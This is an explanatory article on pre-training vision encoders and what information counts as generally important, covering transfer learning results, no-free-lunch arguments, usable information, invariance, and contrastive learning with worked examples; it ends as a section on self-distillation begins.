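# Pre-training vision models before task learning, and what counts as generally important visual information

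## Background: pre-training a vision network before it learns a task

In computer vision, pre-training means training a neural network on a general objective before it learns a particular task. A wildlife survey sorting photographs by species, or a hospital looking for lesions on scans, seldom has many labelled images. Its engineers therefore start with a network that has already learned from a much larger collection of other images, and train it on the new task.

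A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 of them, and no single one reveals much about the scene. An *encoder* is a network, or part of a network, that turns this grid into a shorter list of numbers called the image's *features* (also called an "embedding" or "representation"). ResNet-18, a small encoder in common use, outputs 512 features per image. If an encoder is good for recognising animals, two photographs of cats get similar features even when almost none of their pixels match.

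What an encoder computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million, and they start out random. Training them requires an *objective*, a formula that turns the network's output on an image into a penalty called the loss. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on a batch of images, makes all the changes at once, and moves on to the next batch. Some objectives rely on human labels. The best known uses ImageNet, a collection whose standard version holds about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the right category. In *self-supervised learning*, the target comes from the images themselves, for instance when the network has to fill in a blanked-out region. A *downstream task* is whatever the network learns after pre-training, starting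 from the encoder's features.

### The two stages

The first stage is general training, which is usually long and expensive. Engineers then keep the encoder and discard the parts of the network that served only the general objective, such as the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, which outputs the thousand categories.

In the second stage they attach a new output part, the *head*, and train it on labelled examples of the downstream task. The main choice is whether the encoder's own weights may change as well. If they stay fixed, the encoder is *frozen*. The simplest head on a frozen encoder is linear. For a task with two classes it computes a score

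s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b

where the z's are the 512 features, and the sign of s decides the class. Only 513 numbers remain to be learned, which a few dozen examples can often pin down. Researchers also use such a head as a measuring instrument, and then call it a *linear probe*: since it can do no more than weigh and add, a high score means that the wanted information lies in the features in an easily readable form. A low score is harder to interpret. The information may be missing, or it may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract but a head with a few layers of its own could.

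Freezing the encoder saves computation because it has to process each image only once, and many tasks can then use the same features. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses one frozen encoder for tasks from object detection to segmentation.

The alternative to freezing the encoder is *fine-tuning*, in which training on the downstream task also changes the encoder's weights. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) gives a rule of thumb for choosing between them. With few examples and many weights, fine-tuning risks overfitting, meaning that the network memorises the examples instead of learning what they have in common, so freezing is safer. With more examples, fine-tuning usually improves performance. With a very large number, there is little need to transfer pre-trained features.

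### An example with thirty images

Birchfield (2026) gives a small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model. The downstream task is to tell cats from trucks, with 15 labelled training photographs of each. Guessing would be right half the time. A small network with random starting weights, trained on those 30 images alone, averaged 63.6% accuracy on test images over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

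Birchfield then pre-trained the same kind of network on a toy source task, telling airplanes from automobiles, using 300 images of each and none of cats or trucks. With the encoder frozen and a new linear classifier on top, accuracy was 69.5%. Fine-tuning the encoder as well raised it to 76.7%. The encoder's update steps were about 30 times smaller than the classifier's, so that training on 30 images would not erase what the encoder had learned from the original 600. Both accuracies also varied far less from run to run.

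The last comparison replaced the toy encoder with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. With the encoder frozen and only a linear head trained on the same 30 images, it reached 98.1%, compared with 69.5% for the frozen toy encoder. Birchfield cautions that ImageNet's categories already include cats and several kinds of vehicle, so part of the advantage comes from having seen the target classes before, with labels. ResNet-18 is also a different network. The gap of nearly 29 points therefore doesn't isolate the effect of general pre-training, but it does explain why people with 30 images try an ImageNet encoder first.

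### How the practice developed

In the mid-2000s, pre-training was attractive because it made deep networks trainable at all. Gradient descent from random weights tended to get stuck in poor solutions when a network had more than one or two hidden layers. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, addressed this by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the pixels of handwritten digits. They then froze it and used its outputs as the training data for the next layer. They repeated this for each layer, then adjusted all the layers together. The resulting network misclassified 1.25% of 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.5% for the best ordinary networks that weren't hand-crafted for the problem.

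Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, got similar results with a different building block, the auto-encoder, which learns to reconstruct its own input. They attributed these results to pre-training putting the weights in a region near a good solution. Modelling the input helps only to the extent that its structure is related to the target, a difficulty they encountered and that persists today. When the task was to predict returns on cotton futures, the error was 35.8% after pre-training without labels and 31.4% when pre-training also used labels.

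The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition was trained entirely on labelled images, and researchers soon asked whether its features were useful for other tasks. *DeCAF* (2013) took features from various depths of the network and tested them on other recognition problems. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) did the same with a related network, OverFeat, on tasks increasingly different from the one it was trained for. A linear classifier using 4,096 of OverFeat's features, with simple data augmentation, scored 86.8% on 102 kinds of flower, while the best earlier system, which had taken years of specialised engineering, scored 80.7%. On 200 species of bird it scored 61.8% without the body-part annotations that most rivals relied on.

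Yosinski and colleagues tested which layers of a network can be reused for a new task. They split ImageNet's categories at random into two halves, trained a network on one half, froze its first few layers, and trained new upper layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. These layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and similar ones form whatever the training objective. Higher layers transferred less well, partly because they had become specific to the categories they were trained on, and they transferred even worse when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

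Labelling images costs money, so a line of work in the 2010s trained networks on puzzles whose answers could be generated from the images themselves. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring patches out of a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second had occupied relative to the first. The idea was that placing an ear correctly requires recognising a cat. They left a gap between the patches and shifted them at random by a few pixels so that the network could not rely on lines running across the border. But camera lenses bend colours by slightly different amounts, and the network learned to use the resulting faint green and magenta fringes to tell where on the lens a patch came from. After the researchers removed this colour cue, the learned features raised average precision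 (a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms) on a detection benchmark from 39.8 to 46.3, compared with 54.2 for pre-training on ImageNet's labels.

Other puzzles followed, such as restoring the colours of a grey picture or working out how far an image had been rotated. From about 2018, broader objectives replaced these puzzles. The main ones train an encoder to give matching features to different versions of one image, to predict hidden parts of a scene, or to match images with their captions.

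### What pre-training buys, and when the gain shrinks

The most obvious benefit of pre-training is that a network needs fewer examples to learn a task, which matters most when each example takes time to collect. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See before Learning to Act*, pre-trained networks on vision tasks and then had a robot arm learn to pick up objects by trial and error. After ten minutes of practice with a suction cup, or an hour with a gripper, the arm picked up unfamiliar objects about 80% of the time. In simulation, the choice of vision task mattered. For suction, which needs a flat surface to seal against, pre-training on detecting flat surfaces raised success on new objects from 71% to 100%, while the other vision tasks raised it to between 83% and 90%.

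Pre-training also speeds up learning. In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021), pre-trained detectors converged roughly four times faster than randomly initialised ones. Pre-training improves robustness less reliably. In *Pre-train to Gain* (2025), the researchers corrupted a growing share of the training labels. Self-supervised pre-training on the task's own images kept helping substantially as that share grew, but ImageNet pre-training ended up with little or no advantage over a random start.

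How much of the gain survives when the downstream task has plenty of data is a separate matter, and here the best-known evidence goes against pre-training. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained a standard object detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with about seven marked objects in each. After 180,000 training steps the version with ImageNet pre-training was well ahead, at 40.3 average precision to 36.8. Most earlier comparisons had stopped around there. He and colleagues kept going, and at 540,000 steps the network trained from scratch had 41.3 and the pre-trained one 41.1. The extra steps cost about as much computation as the ImageNet stage would have. They then cut down the number of training images:

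| COCO training images | Pre-trained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch stops catching up with pre-training when the training set shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. The number of images needed depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but an average of only 2.3 objects in each, the network trained from scratch stayed at 77.6 however long it trained, while the pre-trained network scored 82.7. Pre-training also helped least where the score depended on precise location. Networks trained from scratch scored about a point higher under a stricter test of how well the predicted boxes fit, and He and colleagues suggest that learning to name objects does little to help a network locate them.

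This seems to conflict with a finding by Yosinski and colleagues. Even with about 645,000 target images, their fine-tuned networks scored about 1.4 points higher than networks trained for equally long on the target categories alone. But they were transferring from one set of ImageNet categories to another, while He and colleagues were transferring from naming objects to locating them.

A recent study extends the sceptical result to models that answer questions about pictures. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared separately pre-trained encoders with an encoder that started from random weights and was trained jointly with the language model. At equal total computation, the two approaches did about equally well. More pre-training raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4% but did not improve question answering,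 even when the researchers left the computation used for pre-training out of the total. However, the pre-trained encoders saw the same images as the joint training, so pre-training on additional data might still help. The encoder that started from random weights also received general training, by predicting captions, before the model was trained on question-answering examples. The study therefore suggests that a separate first stage is unnecessary, at least at this scale, but not that general training is unnecessary.

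Pre-training sometimes hurts performance. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a self-supervised encoder raised a simulated robot's success rate from 78.1% to 97.0%, while an encoder of another design, pre-trained on ImageNet labels, lowered it from 82.1% to 74.5%. The source images that look most like the target images are not always the best choice. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), pre-training on ImageNet worked better for wildlife photographs than pre-training on a large collection of other wildlife photographs. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), however, an encoder pre-trained on a task close to the target performed best, and one pre-trained on a larger, generic collection did no better than random weights.

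### What an encoder should keep

A photograph contains information about which objects are present, where they are, how they are lit, what their surfaces are made of and where the camera was. An encoder of limited size has to discard some of this information or store it in a form that a simple head cannot use. If the task is known, the encoder can discard whatever does not help, but pre-training happens before the task is known. The colour of the light, for example, interferes with naming objects but is what a system for correcting colour casts has to measure.

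Asking for general features does not solve the problem either. Yosinski and colleagues defined the generality of features learned on one task as the extent to which they can be used for another, and noted that this depends on how similar the two tasks are. Doersch and colleagues wrote that "without labels, it is not even clear *what* should be represented". Every encoder still represents some things and not others. Its makers determine part of this through the labels, puzzle or images they choose, and part by accident, as with the lens fringes. In animals, evolution has determined some of it before birth. It remains to be examined what information each pre-training method favours and whether tasks not yet specified will need it.

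## What it could mean for visual information to be generally important

Researchers often describe the aim of pre-training as learning features that will serve any task. In the doctoral thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2023) writes of generic features for "arbitrary downstream tasks", giving familiar examples such as classification, planning and robotic manipulation. Taken literally, though, "arbitrary" tasks include every question anyone could ask about an image. In that case, it makes no difference which information an encoder of limited size keeps. An example with only eight possible images shows this.

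### Eight images and 256 tasks

Suppose there are only eight images. Each shows a circle or a square, in red or blue, on the left or right, and every combination occurs once, so three yes/no properties, or three bits, identify an image. A task assigns yes or no to each image, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Some correspond to natural questions, such as whether the picture shows a circle, but most don't, such as the labelling that assigns yes only to the red circle on the left and the blue square on the right.

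Now suppose an encoder can keep only two bits, and it keeps shape and colour. It sorts the images into four groups of two: red circles, blue circles, red squares and blue squares. The two images in a group get identical features, so any classifier that uses only these features has to give them the same answer. Such a classifier can solve a task only if the correct answers agree within every group. Each group can have either of two answers, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 tasks are solvable.

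An encoder that instead keeps colour and position also solves 16 tasks. The two encoders share four of these: "is it red?", "is it blue?", yes for everything and no for everything. Each solves twelve tasks that the other cannot. An encoder that pairs up the images by no recognisable property also solves 16.

Partial credit does not distinguish these codes either. Under a random labelling, the two images in a group have the same correct answer half of the time, and the classifier can get both right. Otherwise it gets one of the two right. Averaged over all 256 labellings, every code of this kind scores 75%.

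Labelled examples don't help either. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for seven images and has to predict the eighth. Two of the 256 labellings fit the seven answers, and they differ on the eighth. If all labellings count equally, every prediction method is right half the time, whatever features it uses. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. Any two of the images also have the same answer in exactly 128 labellings, so by this measure a red circle on the left is no more like a red circle on the right than it is like a blue square on the right.

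We can choose between the encoders once we assume which tasks will come up. If the tasks are "is it a circle?", "is it red?" and "is it a red circle?", the encoder that keeps shape and colour solves all three, while the one that keeps colour and position solves only one. Nobody needs all 256 tasks, so the no-free-lunch argument is not an objection to pre-training. But it does mean "generally important" is short for "important for a certain set of tasks", perhaps with some tasks weighted more than others. Anyone who builds an encoder that discards information has assumed such a set, even if they didn't realise it.

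### When an encoder keeps everything

Keeping all three bits gives each image its own features, so a flexible enough head can learn any of the 256 labellings. But if the eight images sit at the corners of a cube, with one direction for each bit, a linear probe can learn only 104 of them. The probe makes a flat cut through the cube, with yes on one side and no on the other. It can't learn "red and on the left, or blue and on the right", for example, because no flat cut separates those four corners from the other four.

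How the encoder represents the information determines which 104 labellings a linear probe can learn. Suppose the encoder replaces the position bit with a new bit that is 1 when the picture is red and on the left, or blue and on the right. No information is lost, because colour and the new bit together determine position. The probe can still learn 104 labellings. The awkward task now requires reading only one feature, but whether the picture is on the left is now one of the 152 labellings the probe cannot learn.

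One could also give the probe eight features, each equal to 1 for a different image and 0 for the others. All 256 labellings then become linearly readable, but the probe has to learn a separate weight for every image, so knowing the labels of seven images doesn't help it predict the label of the eighth.

It is therefore not enough to ask whether information is present in the features. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to measure how much of it a given reader can use. The standard measure, mutual information, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure an intercepted encrypted message can be highly informative about an opponent's plans, because with enough computation one could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear ones.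 H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach when it has to guess the answer Y without the features, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest penalty with the features Z. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

If the family contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If the family contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, the quantity is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

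The eight images show the difference between the two measures. If all eight are equally likely, shape, colour and position together contain one bit of ordinary information about whether a picture is either red and on the left or blue and on the right, but a linear probe can use none of it. After the recoding, the probe can use the whole bit, while the usable information about position falls from one bit to zero.

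Mutual information also never increases with processing, so an encoder's features can't contain more information about a scene than the pixels did. Usable information can increase, as it does when someone decrypts the message. An encoder that is good for recognising cats adds no information about cats, but it puts what was already in the pixels into a form that a simple head can use. The recoding example also shows that when features have to stay short, making the information for one task easy to read may make the information for another hard to read. An encoder's maker therefore has to choose which tasks to favour, even when the encoder discards nothing.

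### Sufficient, minimal and invariant features

Once somebody has named a task, statistics has a clean definition of what to keep. Features Z of an image X are *sufficient* for an answer Y if the image adds nothing about the answer once the features are known. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives the condition in symbols:

I(X; Y | Z) = 0

The image itself is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. Sufficient features are *minimal* if one can compute them from any other sufficient features, so they contain nothing the task does not need. For the task "is it red?", shape and colour together are sufficient, but colour alone is minimal. The same definition applies to a list of tasks. For "is it red?" and "is it a circle?" together, minimal sufficient features contain two bits.

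Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, build a theory of vision on these two ideas. They treat a visual task as a question about a scene. A *nuisance* is anything that changes the image but does not matter to the question. Depending on the task, it may be the viewpoint, the lighting, an object partly blocking the view or the camera settings. They take the best representation to be a minimal sufficient statistic for the task that is also invariant to the nuisances. For an encoder φ and an image x, invariance means that φ(gx) = φ(x) for every nuisance change g, such as a change of lighting. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), which applies similar ideas to neurons, notes that features that are both minimal and sufficient automatically have this invariance.

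Soatto and Chiuso also describe how one could construct such features. To decide whose face is in a photograph, one would try every possible lighting and viewpoint for each candidate and record the photograph's probability under the best-fitting combination. The resulting list of scores does not vary with the actual lighting, and it keeps the photograph's information about identity. For real scenes the list is in general infinitely long, so a practical method can try only a sample of the possibilities. Soatto and Chiuso show that SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor of image patches, is related to such a sampled version, but only under very restrictive assumptions.

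Simpler ways of achieving invariance lose more information. Averaging a picture over all rotations about its centre makes the result insensitive to rotation, but it leaves only a set of concentric rings, from which nobody could recover the original. Soatto and Chiuso point out that this loss need not matter for classification, which is true if the classes differ in their rings. But a 6 and a 9 that are rotated copies of each other have identical rings, so the averaged pictures can't be used to tell them apart.

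The more serious difficulty arises when the task changes. Lighting is a nuisance for recognising a face, but it is needed for judging what time of day a photograph was taken. If an encoder is perfectly invariant to lighting, no head can learn the second task from its features, however many examples it gets. This is consistent with Soatto and Chiuso's theory, which defines nuisances relative to a task and so can determine what to keep only after someone has chosen which tasks matter.

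### Information an agent can affect

Some proposals try to define general importance without listing tasks. Natural latents, for example, are summaries of what many separate parts of a system have in common. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, propose keeping the *control-endogenous state*, which consists of everything the agent can control, such as an object that a robot arm can push, and everything that affects its control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. The rest is *exogenous*. The formal setting, from earlier work by their co-author Efroni and others, divides the state of the world into two parts that evolve separately, only one of which responds to the agent's actions.

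Their example of exogenous information is traffic on a divided freeway. Cars on the far side of the barrier cannot interact with the agent, yet an encoder that has to reconstruct the whole image must represent them all.

The method needs only a stream of images and a record of the agent's actions. A network receives the features of the current image and of an image k steps later, and predicts the first action the agent took in between. The agent's starting and ending positions help with this prediction, but the background doesn't. A bottleneck, which restricts the features to a limited set of discrete codes, removes whatever doesn't help. Lamb and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers exactly the control-endogenous state, provided that there are finitely many such states, actions have predictable effects, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The last condition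 rules out a robot that can break or get stuck.

Varying k matters because features learned by predicting the action between two consecutive images only, as in many earlier methods, can merge states that are far apart. On a real robot arm with nine positions, the one-step version merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts, while the multi-step version distinguished all nine. In a scene with a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys, the learned features tracked the arm and left out the distractions.

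Lamb and colleagues state that these features are sufficient for acting well provided the reward does not depend on the exogenous part. In ordinary life, it often does. For example, a driver on an empty road at night is supposed to stop at a red traffic light. But the driver cannot change the light, and the light does not physically stop the car, so by the definition it is as exogenous as the cars beyond the barrier. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), which proposes a related method, acknowledges that the features will also leave out a goal that appears in the image if the agent has no way of moving it.

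Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, measured this kind of loss in small synthetic images. A patch in one corner encoded a single bit, and the correct action was the one that matched it. The agent could not influence the bit, which varied randomly from step to step. In the main test, Pendharkar trained features with two control-based objectives, and a linear probe then recovered the bit 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training the encoder to reconstruct the image preserved the bit perfectly, along with every irrelevant one. Adding the reward to the training signal also preserved the bit, but without the irrelevant ones, and with rewards on only 2% of the steps, the probe recovered it 77% of the time. The comparison did not include Lamb and colleagues' algorithm, but the bit is exogenous by their definition, so an encoder that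 met their aim would discard it.

The reward is therefore an easy remedy, at least in this toy setting. However, a reward specifies the task, so using one means giving up the attempt to do without a specified task.

### The tasks people actually pose

A more modest assumption is that future tasks will resemble the ones people have posed so far. This answers most of the no-free-lunch argument. *Unified Law for Visual Tasks (The Four Laws of Computer Vision)* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,477 commonly recorded vision tasks from Papers with Code, a catalogue of machine-learning research. Just eleven images allow 2,048 yes/no labellings. The tasks people pose are a tiny fraction of those possible, and an encoder can do well on many of them without doing well on labellings in general.

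Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, turn this assumption into a training method. For each task, they divide the state of the world into a relevant part and a nuisance part. Features that contain only what one task needs will transfer to a second task if that task needs nothing else. An encoder trained on many earlier tasks should keep everything relevant to at least one of them and can ignore the rest.

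They tried this in four visually cluttered simulated environments. In a driving simulator, the earlier tasks were crossing intersections and making left and right turns, and the new task was a longer drive through an unfamiliar area. Good features for the new task include other cars' positions and speeds, and can omit trees, shadows and each car's colour and make. Across the four environments, agents learned new tasks up to twice as efficiently from features shaped by earlier tasks as from features learned without any task information.

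This is decent evidence that past tasks are a useful guide to future tasks of the same family. But the test tasks were similar to the training tasks. In the robot-arm environment, every object in the six test tasks had appeared in at least one of the fifteen training tasks. A less similar task, such as searching for a stolen car, depends on the car's colour and make, which the driving encoder's training favoured discarding.

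A catalogue of recorded tasks has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it includes only tasks that somebody has already thought of. Doersch and colleagues, for instance, had good reason to keep lens fringes out of their puzzle. But the fringes indicate where the centre of the lens was, so someone checking whether a photograph has been cropped might look for them.

### The price of keeping only what known tasks need

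There is a trade-off behind all of these cases. Features that are minimal for the known tasks hold nothing that those tasks do not need, and so they risk being insufficient for a new one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, calculate the loss when the known task is to predict a second view of a scene from the first. Let V₁ be the first view, V₂ the second, T the answer to some later task, and Z the minimal sufficient features of V₁ for predicting V₂. Then

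I(V₁; T) = I(Z; T) + I(V₁; T | V₂)

The left side is all the information in the first view about the later task. The last term is the part missing from the second view, and the minimal features lose all of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video's pictures and sound. The information common to both may be enough to identify a person, but not to track an object across the screen. Since nobody can say in advance which unshared information a later task will need, they recommend keeping more information about the input.

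How much information an encoder must keep depends on how uncertain the future task is. Katende (2026), in *What Must Survive?*, calculates this exactly for linear tasks, where each answer is a weighted sum of the input numbers. An encoder that compresses its input before the task is known must preserve every distinction that any possible task could need. The number of features it needs equals the number of independent weighted sums across all possible tasks. One of Katende's examples is an idealised computer model of a physical system with 64 regions, where any query requires 256 shared numbers and another 128 from a single region. If the region is unknown, the encoder must keep 256 + 64 × 128 = 8,448 numbers. Narrowing the choice to eight regions cuts this to 1,280, and knowing the region cuts it to 384. Every query needs the 256 shared numbers regardless of region, so they are the nearest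 thing in this example to generally important information.

When a representation can hold only limited information, keeping a little of everything can be worse than specialising. In *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, Stiles and Wornell (2026) compared the two strategies on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes. They reduced the features of a frozen ResNet-18 to 32 numbers per face and trained encoders to compress these into codes of a fixed number of bits. A specialist encoder learned to preserve the information that predicts five attributes, including wavy hair and an open mouth. A generalist learned to reconstruct the 32 numbers. Stiles and Wornell then tested both encoders on four other attributes: smiling, eyeglasses, blond hair and youth.

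With codes shorter than about 21 bits, the specialist did better, even though it had not been trained on the test attributes. With longer codes, the generalist did better, because the specialist had discarded information that the new tasks needed and extra bits could not restore it. Across all 28 possible pairs of the training objectives tested, 13 reversed order between the smallest and largest bit budgets.

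Which information matters most can change with the bit budget, even when the tasks stay the same. In a second experiment, Stiles and Wornell trained encoders directly on a mixture of two tasks involving small synthetic shapes. Three quarters of the weight was on estimating a shape's horizontal position to moderate precision, and one quarter was on estimating its vertical position to high precision. Encoders with few bits preserved horizontal position better, because that task came up more often. Above about 5.3 bits, close to the value their theory predicts, encoders preserved vertical position better, because more detail would barely improve the common task but could still improve the rare one. Swapping the two directions reversed the result. Stiles and Wornell designed this pair of tasks to produce the effect, and they leave open how common it is among natural tasks.

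More encouragingly, their theory implies that if no task has a signal-to-noise ratio above 2 in any direction of the input, one fixed objective stays within 16% of the best achievable loss at every budget. Constructing that objective requires knowing every task and its weight.

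## Learning what different views of an image have in common

Nobody can list every task an encoder will be used for, but it is easier to list changes to an image that usually don't matter. A cropped or recoloured photograph of a cat, for example, still shows the same cat. An engineer can choose such changes, apply them to make several versions of each image, called *views*, and train the encoder to produce similar features for all views of the same image. For still photographs, the changes are usually random edits, known as augmentations. Neighbouring video frames, or a video's pictures and its sound, can also serve as views. The choice of edits replaces a list of tasks as the guide to what the encoder should keep, because training doesn't reward it for keeping information that the edits change.

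### Contrastive learning step by step

In *contrastive learning*, each training step takes a batch of photographs and makes two views of each, for instance by randomly cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring it. The encoder turns every view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns those into a shorter list of numbers. Gradient descent then changes the weights so that two views of the same photograph get more similar outputs and views of different photographs get less similar ones.

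If an encoder were trained only to give matching views similar features, it could score perfectly by giving every image the same features. This failure is called *collapse*.

The usual loss is InfoNCE. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity, between −1 and 1, of the first view of photograph i and the second view of photograph j. For a batch of K photographs, the loss on photograph i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / (exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + exp(sᵢK/τ)) ]

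The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for the first view from the K second views. The number τ, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose a batch contains a cat, a dog and a truck, and τ is 0.5:

| First view | Similarity to second view of cat | of dog | of truck | Probability of right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 |
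| Dog | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 51% | 0.68 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 69% | 0.37 |

For the cat, the three exponentials are 6.05, 3.32 and 1.22, so the right match has probability 6.05/10.59, or 57%. The negative logarithm of that is 0.56, and the average loss over the batch is 0.54. A collapsed encoder would make all nine similarities equal to 1. Each match would then have probability 1/3 and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10, so minimizing the loss discourages collapse.

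Most of the cat's loss comes from its resemblance to the dog, which receives 73% of the probability assigned to wrong answers. At a temperature of 0.1, the dog would receive 99%. Lower temperatures therefore focus training on telling apart the most similar images.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, point out that log K minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views. If the losses above were typical, the views would share at least 0.56 natural units, or about 0.8 bits. To lower the loss, the encoder has to extract more of what the views have in common, because information in only one of them doesn't help.

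### Choosing views means choosing what to keep

Tian and colleagues tested this with short videos in which a handwritten digit drifts across a photograph. The first view was a sequence of frames, and the second was a single image that shared some properties with a later frame and was random in the others. After contrastive training, they froze the encoder and trained linear heads to identify the digit, locate it and classify the background. There were ten digits and ten kinds of background, so guessing either one would be wrong about 90% of the time.

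| What the views shared | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

When the views shared only one property, the features did best on the task that tested that property and usually did badly on the others. But when the views shared all three properties, a linear head could recover almost nothing about the digit from the features. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contains the most information, so the encoder can match the views by background alone. The features can therefore leave out a property that the views share if another shared property makes the matching easy.

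They propose that good views share what the task needs and as little else as possible. In symbols, for an image x, views v₁ and v₂ and a task with answer y, one should minimise

I(v₁; v₂) subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

This is the minimal sufficient statistic again, and the rule can't be applied without knowing y. Tian and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a network to design the views. The network recoded an image's colours and split the result into two parts that shared as little information as possible. Without labels, it usually removed too much of the shared information, and its results varied from run to run. A linear probe on a ten-class dataset reached 82.4% accuracy (± 3.2 points), barely above the 81.5% for ordinary colour channels. When the network also used 5,000 labelled images to learn what the two parts had to keep, the probe reached 86.0%.

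Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the harm a badly chosen edit can do. They trained an encoder on 100 ImageNet categories and used a linear probe to predict which of four orientations an image was in. When they added random rotation to the edits, the probe's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy at naming objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

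Their remedy is to attach several projection heads to one encoder. One head has to give matching outputs for all views of an image, whatever edits were made. Each of the other heads has to distinguish views that differ by one particular edit. The colour head, for example, has to treat two differently coloured copies of a bird as different images. The shared encoder's features therefore have to contain the information that every head needs. When this design was trained with rotation as one of the edits, the probe identified the orientation 65.2% of the time, and object accuracy was 80.2%.

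The separate heads also show which tasks need colour. Features from the head that ignores all the edits gave 38.5% accuracy at identifying 1,010 species of plants and animals in photographs. Adding the colour head's features raised this to 42.9%, but raised accuracy on ordinary objects only from 78.5% to 79.7%. Part of each gain may come from having more features, but colour evidently matters more for telling species apart. Keeping information can also reduce accuracy. Adding the texture head's features improved species recognition too, but lowered accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 48.0% to 44.1%.

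With heads for colour, rotation and texture, the full method reached 45.9% on species classification. Ordinary contrastive learning with the same edits and several heads reached 43.4%, so separating the invariances added about 2.5 points. The method trains the model to keep only the properties that have their own head. Xiao and colleagues flipped images at random but had no head for flipping, so these properties do not include whether an animal faces left or right.

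### What the theory guarantees

How completely can contrastive training separate what the edits change from what they leave alone? Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give a mathematical answer. They assume that a smooth, invertible function f produces each image from hidden variables, which fall into two groups. The *content* c stays exactly the same under every edit, while the *style* s may change:

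original view = f(c, s), edited view = f(c, s̃)

Under certain conditions, training with an objective like InfoNCE provably recovers the content up to an invertible recoding, so the features contain all of the content and none of the style. But the recoding can be any invertible function, so a linear probe may be unable to read a property that the features contain.

"Content" here means only what the edits leave unchanged. If the edits include recolouring, colour counts as style, even if a later task needs it. The proof allows style to depend on content. A banana's shape makes yellow likely, so a head could guess that a banana is yellow from features that contain no colour information, but it could not tell a ripe banana from an unripe one of the same shape.

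The theorem seems to conflict with the results on the digit videos, where the encoder left out shared properties. This is probably because the theorem applies to an encoder that has reached the lowest possible loss. A real encoder can achieve most of the reduction in loss by encoding the background alone, and training may then make little further progress.

### Self-distillation

InfoNCE prevents collapse by comparing each image with others. The DINO family of encoders, developed at Meta, instead uses *self-distillation*, in which one copy of a network, the student, learns to match the outputs of another, the teacher. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) describes the procedure and tests its components experimentally.

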